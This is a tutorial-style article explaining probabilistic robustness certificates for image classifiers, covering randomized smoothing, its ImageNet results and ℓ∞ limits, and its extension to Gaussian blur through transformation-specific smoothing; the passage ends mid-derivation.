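# Probabilistic certificates for neural networks against noise and blur, and their limits in security-critical use

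## What is a robustness certificate, and what makes one probabilistic?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no disturbance from a stated set changes a particular classifier's answer for a particular input. Most research on these certificates concerns neural networks that recognise what is in a picture.

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three in a colour picture), and the labels might be the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label through many layers of simple arithmetic and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights used in this arithmetic, often millions of them, until the network labels a large collection of example pictures correctly. The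 trained network is usually accurate on new pictures of the same sort, but this doesn't guarantee that it will still be correct if someone alters one of those pictures slightly.

### Adversarial examples, noise and blur

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a correctly labelled picture that would make a network give a different label. They found one for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. The changed pictures, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. They got an image network to label every photograph in one set an ostrich, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is under two grey levels out of 255.

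The direction of these changes matters far more than their size. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and accuracy was still 51%. Chosen changes about one sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. Examples built against one network also misled a second, smaller one 20.3% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise caused the second network no errors. The weakness has persisted, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) attributes it to most convolutional networks, a standard type in image recognition.

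Noise and blur often occur without an attacker. A camera sensor adds noise, a small random error in each pixel, most visibly in poor light. Blur occurs when an out-of-focus lens, a shaking mount or a fast-moving object spreads the light from each point over several pixels. An attacker can also cause these changes deliberately. Someone who can edit the image file can choose the noise value for each pixel, or try different blurs until the label changes, and someone who can reach only the camera can still smear the lens or knock it out of focus. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, gives rotating the camera and sticking tiny stickers on road signs as examples of physical attacks on self-driving cars.

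*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) accordingly separates a stochastic setting, where the disturbance is random, from an adversarial one, where someone designs it to fool the model. Knowing that a random disturbance rarely changes the label may be enough to guard against accidents, but it is of little use against an attacker, who searches for the rare case. The MNIST figures show that a network can withstand random noise and still fail on every smaller, deliberately chosen change.

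### Tested and certified robustness

The obvious way to check a defended network is to attack it. If the best known attacks fail, the network has tested (or "empirical") robustness. But an attack can fail either because no harmful disturbance exists or because the attack was not good enough, and the experiment doesn't show which. Checking every possible disturbance is infeasible. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and even if each can only go up one grey level, go down one, or stay the same, there are about 10³⁷⁴ versions to check.

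The second explanation repeatedly proved right. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, name two prominent defences that withstood the attacks of their day but fell to stronger ones. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, recall an argument that adversarial examples would hardly matter in the physical world because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the picture. Other researchers then built examples that survive these changes. The best-known count comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, who examined nine uncertified defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference and defeated six completely and one partly, under the conditions in which each defence was claimed to work.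 They also pointed out that a defender has to rule out every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

A defender can only show that with a proof, so researchers turned to certificates. A classifier has certified robustness on an input when a proof shows that no attack in a stated set can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. In an early example, Raghunathan and colleagues had a small MNIST network that mislabelled 4.2% of undisturbed test pictures, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 (on a 0-to-1 scale) could raise the error above 35%. The network therefore had a certified accuracy of at least 65% at that disturbance size. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and provably continues to label correctly under any disturbance up to the stated size.

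That 35% is an upper limit, and the true worst case may be much better. According to Kumari, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) in *Trust, But Verify*, testing gives an upper estimate of a classifier's robustness, because a stronger attack may still be found, and certification gives a lower bound, because a tighter proof may be. When the two are far apart, either the attack is weak or the proof is loose.

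### The parts of a certificate

A robustness certificate must specify the input, the classifier, the set of allowed disturbances, and the claim being proved. For example, it might state that for a particular photograph x, a classifier g, and every Gaussian blur of strength 4 or less, g gives the blurred photograph the same label as x. If any part changes, the proof no longer applies. This certificate therefore doesn't cover noise or any other photograph, even if it shows the same road sign a second later.

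A certificate covers whether the classifier's answer stays constant, not whether it is right. If a classifier consistently mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign, a procedure can certify that mistake like any other answer. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the classifier also labels correctly. A certificate also doesn't establish that the input is clean. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on the security value of certificates, objects to describing the certified distance as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because this implies that the picture at the centre is itself clean. If someone tampered with the picture before it reached the classifier, the certificate applies to the area around the tampered picture.

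Security researchers call the set of allowed disturbances the threat model. Li formally defines it as a family of sets that grow with a single number, so any disturbance allowed at one value is also allowed at every larger value. For rotation, the number could be the largest angle in degrees. Because the sets are nested, we can summarize a certificate by its certified radius R, the largest disturbance size up to which the certificate holds.

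A refusal to certify is less informative than a certificate. Exact methods, which certify whenever the claim is true, exist only for fairly small networks, so most procedures are conservative and fail to certify some inputs that are in fact robust. With these procedures, "not certified" means that the proof failed, which doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

### How large is a disturbance?

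Noise can change each pixel separately, so researchers need a rule for combining many small changes into a single size, and they mostly use one of two. For example, a disturbance might change the pixels of a three-pixel picture by +0.03, −0.04 and +0.12.

- The ℓ2 size is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root. Here that is √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.0144) = √0.0169 = 0.13.
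- The ℓ∞ size is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. Here that is 0.12.

If all three pixels change by 0.12, the ℓ∞ size is still 0.12, but the ℓ2 size rises to about 0.21. An ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every pixel, as long as no single pixel changes by more than the limit. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change, so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. For real photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8.

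When an image has many pixels, the two measures can give very different sizes for the same change. The MNIST proof of Raghunathan and colleagues allows each of the 784 pixels to change by up to 0.1, which permits an ℓ2 size of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A radius therefore means little without its measure, and comparing two certificates requires first knowing which measure each one uses.

### Blurring a row of pixels by hand

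Unlike noise, blur replaces each pixel's value with a weighted average of that pixel and its neighbours. The weights form a small grid called a kernel, and applying the kernel across the whole picture is called convolution. For a single row of pixels, the kernel can be a row of weights such as ¼, ½, ¼. Each pixel's new value is then a quarter of its left neighbour, plus half of itself, plus a quarter of its right neighbour.

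Take a row that crosses the edge between a dark area and a bright one:

10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90

The third pixel becomes ¼·10 + ½·10 + ¼·90 = 30. The fourth becomes ¼·10 + ½·90 + ¼·90 = 70. The second and fifth have neighbours equal to themselves and keep their values. The two end pixels lack a neighbour on one side, and the usual remedy is to pretend that the row continues with the same value, so they do not change either. The blurred row is:

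10, 10, 30, 70, 90, 90

The sharp step has turned into a slope. A wider kernel would give a longer slope, and a kernel with some negative weights can do the reverse and sharpen the edge. In a full picture the kernel is a square grid, and the sum runs over neighbours above and below as well. (Convolutional networks take their name from the same operation. Their layers apply kernels whose weights come from training.)

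In a Gaussian blur, the weights follow a bell curve, highest in the middle and falling off smoothly on all sides. The blur strength s is the variance of that curve in squared pixels, which measures how far the weights spread from the centre. The three weights above have a variance of ¼·1 + ½·0 + ¼·1 = 0.5, so they act roughly like a very mild Gaussian blur with s = 0.5.

Even this mild blur is a large disturbance by the ℓ2 measure. In the example it changed two pixels by 20 grey levels each, an ℓ2 size of about 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the same edge runs from top to bottom of a grey picture 224 pixels high, the total is about 1.66. An attacker allowed a change of that size could also turn two pixels from black to white. Blurring a real photograph usually produces an even larger change, because it has many edges, most of them sharper than this one. A certificate that covered blur through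 its ℓ2 size would therefore have to cover an enormous number of pictures that no blur produces. It makes more sense to define the set by the blur itself, as all versions of this picture with s up to some limit, because that leaves one adjustable number instead of the one per pixel that free noise has.

### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

A deterministic certificate is computed without sampling, so its claim is true if the method is sound and the computation is carried out correctly. A probabilistic certificate relies on random samples, which may be unrepresentative, so the procedure can certify a false claim. The probability that it does so is at most a stated value α, called the failure probability.

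*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey, covers both kinds of certificate with one definition, based on what a procedure must do when the claim is false because the set contains a harmful disturbance. A deterministic procedure must always decline to certify in that case. A probabilistic procedure must decline with probability at least 1 − α for any input, including one that an attacker picked.

A probabilistic certificate covers every disturbance within the radius, and α refers to the chance that the procedure issues a false certificate, not to the share of disturbances that get through. If α = 0.001 meant that only 99.9% of the disturbances within the radius were harmless, the certificate would be nearly useless against an attacker, who needs only one of the rest.

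Randomized smoothing, for example, starts from a base classifier, which is an ordinary trained network, and builds a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the base classifier gives most often on randomly disturbed copies of the input. The base classifier gives each class with a fixed probability, but nobody can compute that probability exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from a sample of copies and derives a radius from the estimate. If a disturbance of ℓ2 size 0.4 changes the smoothed classifier's answer for some photograph, then a radius of 0.5 is false for that photograph. Each run of the procedure draws fresh random copies, so the estimate varies between runs even though the photograph and the smoothed classifier stay the same. Most runs return a radius below 0.4 or abstain, which means that they return no answer because the vote is too close to call.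 With α = 0.001, the probability that a run returns a radius that is too large is at most one in a thousand. Cohen and colleagues used this value in most of their experiments, with 100,000 noisy copies per picture for the estimate.

### Where smoothing came from

The idea grew out of differential privacy, a way of adding randomness to computations on a database so that changing one person's row barely shifts the probabilities of the possible results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the rows. If a network's random noise satisfies the privacy condition, a small change to the pixels can shift its average scores only a little, so a label with a big enough lead must keep it. This test involves no chance if the average scores are known exactly, but for a large network they are not, so Lecuyer and colleagues estimated them by sampling, which introduced a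 probability of failure. Accepting this risk gave them the first certified defence to work on a large network for ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs, when other certified methods worked only on small networks. A second group soon proved a stronger guarantee with tools from information theory. Cohen and colleagues then dropped the privacy argument and proved the largest radius that can be derived from the vote shares alone, for Gaussian noise and ℓ2 size.

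## How does adding random noise produce a guarantee?

An ordinary network's answer can change abruptly when a few pixels change slightly, but if the network votes on many noisy copies of the picture, the vote shares can only change gradually. After a small change to the picture, the set of likely noisy copies mostly overlaps the original set, and the network's answers in the overlap count in both votes. The guarantee comes from calculating how much the vote shares can change when the picture changes by a given amount.

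### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the base classifier and x a picture, written as a list of d numbers on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. Add to each number an independent random value ε drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g is then

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

P is the probability over the random noise, and N(0, σ²I) denotes noise with variance σ² in every number and no correlation between the numbers. The noise level σ is the same for every picture.

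With σ = 0.5, the noise moves about a third of the values by more than half the full brightness range. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the noise in it has an ℓ2 size close to σ√d, or 194. The certificate usually covers disturbances of size about 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes drown out the small deliberate one.

### The theorem

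Suppose that on noisy copies of x the base classifier returns class A with probability pA, and the runner-up, class B, with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every disturbed picture x + δ, provided that the ℓ2 size of δ is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share back to a position. Half the curve lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below 1, 97.7% below 2, and 99.9% below 3.09. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a vote share therefore gives a number of standard deviations, and multiplying that number by σ gives a distance between pictures.

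If pA = 0.7 and pB = 0.2, for example, R = (σ/2)(0.52 + 0.84) = 0.68σ. In practice people rarely estimate pB separately. They assume the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to a single rival, so that pB = 1 − pA. The bell curve is symmetric, which makes Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) equal to −Φ⁻¹(pA), and the formula shrinks to its common form:

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

In the example, this simplification gives a radius of 0.52σ, which is smaller than before but still valid. It gives a radius only if pA is above one half. Cohen and colleagues observed that most of the votes that don't go to the top class go to a single other class, so the simplification usually reduces the radius only slightly.

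The theorem applies to any f, including networks of any size or design and classifiers that aren't networks, because the proof uses only f's vote shares. It does assume exact arithmetic, which a computer only approximates. Methods that analyze a network layer by layer have to handle each layer type separately, and they give looser bounds or run more slowly as the network grows. This is why smoothing produced certificates on ImageNet before they did.

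### Why the radius is what it is

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B, and one fixed disturbance δ. We know f returns A with probability at least pA on noisy copies of x. We need to determine whether it still returns A more than half the time on noisy copies of x + δ.

Nobody can check f at every point, so the proof uses the worst case. Of all classifiers that return A with probability pA on the original cloud, it takes the one that returns A least often on the shifted cloud. If A still has a majority on the shifted cloud with that classifier, it also has one with f.

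A two-class classifier can be described by the region of points where it returns A. This region must hold a share pA of the original cloud, and in the worst case it holds as little as possible of the shifted cloud. Where the shifted cloud is thin relative to the original, including a point adds a lot to the required share and little to the share after the shift. We can therefore construct the worst-case region by adding points in order of the ratio of shifted to original density, lowest first, until it holds pA of the original cloud. This reasoning is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for telling which of two distributions produced a sample.

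For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio at z is exp(δᵀz/σ² + a constant), where δᵀz measures how far z lies in the direction of δ. The ratio rises in that direction and stays constant in directions perpendicular to it, so the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. To hold a share pA of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x.

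Now shift the cloud. Its centre moves towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 size of δ, and the share that remains on A's side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

A's worst-case share is more than one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the theorem. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.989, a disturbance of size 0.5 can lower A's share to 0.90 at worst, and a disturbance of size 1.0 can lower it to 0.61. At about 1.15 the share reaches one half and the guarantee ends. Only the length of δ matters, because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the certified set is an ℓ2 ball. With more than two classes, the same argument also gives the largest share B could reach, and R is the distance at which A's lowest possible share equals B's highest.

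The base classifier could be the flat-boundary one, whose smoothed version changes its answer just beyond R, so no one can derive a larger radius from the vote shares alone. A particular network may still be much more robust than its radius suggests. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example on a single line, with σ = 1. In it, f returns B on a short band around zero and A everywhere else, and the band is sized so that A wins 54% of the votes at the centre. Moving either way from the centre only increases A's share, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere, even though the 54% share gives a radius of only 0.1 at the centre.

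An attack on a smoothed ImageNet classifier tested how loose the certified radius R is for a real network. Searching just outside the certified region, it found a disturbance that changed the classifier's answer within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%. The certificate therefore covers at least half of the true safe distance for about half the images. For the rest, the attack doesn't show whether it covers that much.

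### From votes to a certificate

The theorem needs pA, and a computer can only estimate pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, which they call CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies (they used 100) and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on a large, fresh set of n noisy copies (they used 100,000) and count the votes k for the candidate.
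3. From k and n, compute a lower bound on pA that is wrong with probability at most α.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be fresh because chance tends to inflate the winning class's share of the vote, so measuring that share on the same copies that picked the class would give too high an estimate. With the class fixed in advance, its vote count is binomial, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Picking the wrong class in the first step rarely does harm, because that class will normally have a share below one half and the procedure will abstain.

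The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. The bound is the value of the true share p at which a count of k or more would have a probability of exactly α. If the true share were any lower, a count that high would be even less likely. The bound is calculated from the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation, so it is valid for small samples as well as large ones.

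Suppose the candidate receives 99,000 of 100,000 votes, with α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. The observed share is 0.99, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. If we knew the true share was 0.99, the radius would be 1.16, so allowing for an unlucky sample reduces it only slightly. The reduction is larger with a smaller sample. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the observed share is the same, but the bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

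A user who wants only an answer, without a radius, can run PREDICT, which takes less computation. It counts votes on a single sample of noisy copies and abstains unless the leading class is far enough ahead of the runner-up. On undisturbed ImageNet images, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per image, 4% with 1,000, and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make it abstain more often by choosing a disturbance within the certified radius that leaves the top two classes almost level. The smoothed classifier's true answer stays the same, but PREDICT often can't establish it from a modest sample. The certificate therefore gives less protection against abstentions than against wrong answers.

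### The 2019 ImageNet result and the choice of σ

For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, as the base classifier. They trained it on noisy pictures, because a network that has only seen clean ones performs badly on noise this heavy. They trained one network for each of three noise levels and certified 500 test images with each. Their headline figure is a certified accuracy of 49% for ℓ2 disturbances below 0.5, or 127/255. Random guessing among the thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time. These are their certified accuracies in per cent, by noise level and radius:

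| σ | No disturbance | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros appear because, with a fixed number of copies, even a unanimous vote yields only a limited multiple of σ.

The columns show the trade-off. For a given vote share, the radius is proportional to σ, so doubling the noise would double every radius if the votes stayed the same. But the votes change, because heavier noise hides more of the picture and the base classifier makes more mistakes. Going from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1.00 makes certificates at radius 2 and 3 possible, but accuracy on undisturbed pictures falls from 67% to 44%. An operator has to choose σ before seeing the attack, so protecting against large disturbances means accepting lower accuracy on clean pictures.

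### Removing the noise before classifying

R depends only on σ and the vote share, so anything that makes the base classifier more accurate on noisy pictures also enlarges its certificates. The first improvements came from training the base classifier, either on adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier or directly for a large radius. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) compares methods from 2019 onwards and lists the best of these training methods at 57% for radius 0.5 and about 45% for radius 1.0.

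In 2020 Salman and colleagues introduced another approach, denoised smoothing, which makes existing classifiers usable without retraining. It passes each noisy copy through a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it still applies if we treat the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier. The first results were poor. Lei and colleagues list 33% at radius 0.5, well below the 2019 figure.

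Better denoisers changed that. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to estimate the noise in a picture at many noise levels. It generates pictures by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues took an existing diffusion model, selected the noise level that matched σ, and had it remove all the estimated noise in one step. Lei and colleagues reran this method with a mid-sized classifier and obtained 61% at radius 0.5 and 41% at radius 1.0. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, obtained 64% and 52% with a larger classifier. Neither classifier was specially trained on noisy pictures.

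*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that removing the noise over several steps, as the generator normally does, adds randomness that consistently lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Lei and colleagues saw the same effect in a multi-step method, which scored 57% at radius 0.5, compared with 61% for the single step. The multi-step method reached 65% when it cleaned each noisy copy five times and took a vote, but this required 52 minutes per image.

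Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, studied the errors left by the single denoising step. If ε is the true noise in standard units and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it, the cleaned picture equals x + σ(ε − ε̂). Any error in the estimate stays in the picture, multiplied by σ, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it trained on. To correct this, they search for noise values whose cleaned pictures mislead the classifier most, and train it further on those pictures. They report 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, and claim the best results to date.

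Lei and colleagues instead replaced the two networks with one. They first trained it to produce matching internal representations for pictures at neighbouring noise levels, from nearly clean to nearly pure noise, and then trained it on class labels. It processes each noisy copy in a single pass, so it needs far less computation than the diffusion methods.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
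|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 33 | 14 | not given |
| One-step diffusion, 2022 method, rerun by Lei and colleagues | 61 | 41 | 21 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64 | 51 | 33 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 |

The last row is uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, with 10,000 noisy copies each, so 74% means 74 images. The random choice of images alone gives that figure a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 82%. For the 64% that Lei and colleagues measured on 500 images, the interval is about 60% to 68%. Because these intervals overlap and the studies used different classifiers, the table doesn't show which method is better. The rise since 2019 is much larger than these margins. The figures also somewhat overstate every method's performance, because the authors pick the best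 σ for each radius and no single classifier achieves a whole row.

Work from 2026 has focused on speed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as approximately linear near the input. It reports that certification is almost ten times as fast as with standard smoothing, and that certified accuracy is higher on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. *RRISE* (2026) explores training a second model to estimate the radius, because certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by sampling at the 2019 settings would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

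### Choosing the noise for each picture

Better denoising raises accuracy at every σ but does not remove the trade-off. Sun and colleagues found that the σ giving the largest radius varies widely across CIFAR-10 test pictures, so a single value is a poor fit for many of them.

Choosing σ separately for each picture can invalidate the guarantee, because the proof compares two noise clouds of the same width. If a small disturbance could also change the chosen σ, the clouds could differ in width and the theorem would no longer apply. Sun and colleagues solved this by smoothing the choice of σ as well. One smoothed classifier chooses σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which that choice can't change. A second uses that σ to classify the picture and certifies its own radius. The overall certified radius is the smaller of the two. Random sampling can make either certificate wrong,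 so each stage is allotted half of the permitted failure probability α.

On ImageNet their adaptive classifier, with some further training, certified 61% of pictures at radius 0.5, 48% at radius 1.0 and 17% at radius 2.0. This beats an earlier adaptive method at the first two radii, but it doesn't match the best fixed σ at any radius. A fixed σ of 0.5, without the further training, did better up to radius 1.5 (64% at 0.5 and 52% at 1.0), and a fixed σ of 1.0 did better at radius 2.0 (24%). The advantage of the adaptive classifier is that it can serve the whole range of radii. The classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies nothing at radius 2.0, and the one with σ = 1.0 gets only 56% of undisturbed pictures right, against 74% for the adaptive one.

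### The limit on per-pixel guarantees

All these radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm. Much of the research on attacks uses ℓ∞ instead, typically letting the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 or 16 grey levels out of 255. An ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ one, because an ℓ2 radius of R covers every change of up to R/√d per pixel value, where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, √d is about 388, so a radius of 1 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 1/388 per pixel value, or about 0.66 of a grey level. Even a radius of 3, which Hedayatnia and colleagues certified for 29% of their images, covers only about two grey levels.

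Covering 8 grey levels in this way would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. If the winning class gets 99% of the votes, that radius requires σ = 5.2, a noise standard deviation about five times the whole brightness range.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other measures of size. This worked for some measures, but three 2020 papers showed that it can't work well for ℓ∞. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise distribution that guarantees a given ℓ∞ radius for all base classifiers must have variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixel values.

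Their argument depends on the guarantee holding for all base classifiers. One such classifier returns A if the noise cloud looks unshifted and B if it looks shifted. If the two clouds are easy to tell apart, a small shift changes its vote and the guarantee fails. The noise must therefore be spread widely enough to hide every shift the attacker is allowed to make. An attacker who may change each number by e can produce shifts of ℓ2 length up to e√d, in many perpendicular directions, and hiding all of them takes a variance proportional to d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so certifying in ℓ2 and dividing by √d is close to the best smoothing can do.

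*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) also concludes that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice as d grows. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds that if the certificate uses only the vote share, no smoothing method can certify useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius that shrinks more slowly than 1/√d.

The same paper suggests a way around this limit, which is to collect more information about the base classifier than its vote share. The detector in Blum and colleagues' proof is an artificial worst case, and extra measurements might show that a real network behaves nothing like it. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) acknowledges that the 2020 results make smoothing look doomed for large images, and analyses the certification step to see how far the limits apply. This work is theoretical, and the ImageNet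 certificates described above still use only the vote share.

A second reply to Blum and colleagues, who expect the required noise to swamp the image eventually, is that larger images can also tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues had already argued. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 56 × 56 picture with a quarter of the noise, so the larger version can take four times the σ and still be as readable. Its ℓ2 radius can then be four times as large, but so is √d, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same. Higher resolution therefore needn't make the per-pixel guarantee worse, but this argument gives no reason to expect it to improve beyond a grey level or two.

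This limit comes from the attacker's free choice at every pixel, which smoothing over blur strength doesn't have to cover.

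## How is the guarantee extended to Gaussian blur?

An attacker who can only blur a picture controls only one number, the blur strength s. The smoothed classifier therefore votes on copies of the picture with random amounts of blur instead of random pixel noise. The proof bounds how much the vote can change when the attacker adds blur.

### Why an ℓ2 certificate doesn't cover blur

An ℓ2 certificate covers any blur whose total effect on the pixels is smaller than R, but very few blurs are that mild. In the earlier example of a picture 224 pixels high with a single edge, a blur of strength 0.5 caused a change of ℓ2 size 1.66. With s = 36, a kernel radius of √36 = 6 pixels, the change is about 5.6. This is more than pixel noise with σ = 1.00 can certify from 100,000 copies, which is about 3.8 even if the vote is unanimous. A real photograph has many edges, so the same blur would usually change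 it more.

Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, describe this as a general obstacle to certifying semantic transformations, their term for changes such as blur, rotation or brightness shifts that leave the content of a picture recognisable. (TSS stands for transformation-specific smoothing.)

Gaussian blur has only one parameter, its strength, but testing many strengths cannot guarantee that the network's answer stays the same. Strength varies continuously, so the answer could change somewhere between two tested values. Testing every case works only for changes with finitely many versions, such as moving a picture by a whole number of pixels.

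### Smoothing over a parameter

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) developed an early version of the idea for rotations and translations in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. They took the vote over random values of the transformation's parameter, such as the angle. For rotations, the certificate then gives a range of angles.

Rotation causes a difficulty that pixel noise doesn't. A rotated pixel usually lands between grid points, so the computer has to estimate each new pixel from several old ones (interpolation) and then round the result. A picture rotated twice by 15° therefore differs slightly from the same picture rotated once by 30°. If an attacker rotates the picture by 15° and the smoothed classifier then rotates it by a random angle, the result isn't exactly a single rotation of the original, and the proof has to allow for the difference.

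Fischer and colleagues offered three defences, whose guarantees were heuristic, distributional or individual depending on how each bounded this error. According to Li and colleagues, a strict bound on ImageNet took too much computation and was too loose, so Fischer's group estimated the error by sampling. The resulting certificate covered 16% of ImageNet pictures for rotations of up to 30°, but only against an attacker who picks angles at random, not one who searches for the worst angle.

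### Two blurs make one

Li and colleagues sorted transformations by whether they have this problem. Write φ(x, a) for the picture x after a transformation with parameter a. The transformation is resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter:

φ(φ(x, a), b) = φ(x, γₐ(b)).

The function γₐ gives the combined parameter, which may depend on a and b but not on the picture. The definition also requires γₐ to be smooth and to give different results for different values of b, so that we can calculate the distribution of the combined parameter when b is random. In the simplest case, γₐ(b) = a + b, and the transformation is called additive.

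Gaussian blur is additive. A blur of strength s followed by a blur of strength t equals a single blur of strength s + t:

φ(φ(x, s), t) = φ(x, s + t).

Blurring an image with a Gaussian kernel of variance s and then with one of variance t is equivalent to blurring it once with a Gaussian kernel of variance s + t. Because convolution is associative, the two blurs are equivalent to a single blur with the convolution of the two kernels. The Fourier transform, which describes a kernel by how much it weakens each spatial frequency ω, turns this convolution into multiplication. The transform of a Gaussian kernel with variance s is exp(−2π²ω²s), so multiplying the two transforms gives exp(−2π²ω²(s + t)), which is the transform of a Gaussian kernel with variance s + t.

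The small kernel ¼, ½, ¼ shows the same addition. Convolving it with itself gives 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16, 1/16. The variance of the original kernel is 0.5, and the variance of the new one is 4·(1/16) + 1·(4/16) + 0 + 1·(4/16) + 4·(1/16) = 1. Variances add in this way for any two such kernels. The Gaussian has the further advantage that the combined kernel is again a Gaussian, so one number still describes it. (The lemma concerns ideal kernels, which a computer can only approximate on a pixel grid.)

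When one Gaussian blur follows another, their strengths add, where strength is the square of the kernel radius. A blur with a radius of 3 pixels followed by one with a radius of 4 gives a radius of 5, because 9 + 16 = 25.

### The general condition

Let S be a random blur strength. The smoothed classifier for blur is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(φ(x, S)) = c) is largest.

If an attacker first blurs the picture by s, the base classifier receives φ(φ(x, s), S), which equals φ(x, s + S). This is still a blurred copy of the original picture, so the attack only shifts the distribution of blur strengths up by s. The proof therefore compares two distributions of a single number. This comparison doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so the 1/√d limit on per-pixel guarantees doesn't apply.

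Li and colleagues proved a condition that holds for any distribution of S, using the same Neyman–Pearson argument as for pixel noise. Let ξ(p) be the smallest vote share that a class can have after the attack if its share before the attack was at least p. Class A then keeps at least ξ(pA). All classes other than B had a combined share of at least 1 − pB, so they keep at least ξ(1 − pB), and B gets at most 1 − ξ(1 − pB). Class A is certain to stay ahead of B if ξ(pA) is larger than this, or

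ξ(pA) + ξ(1 − pB) > 1.

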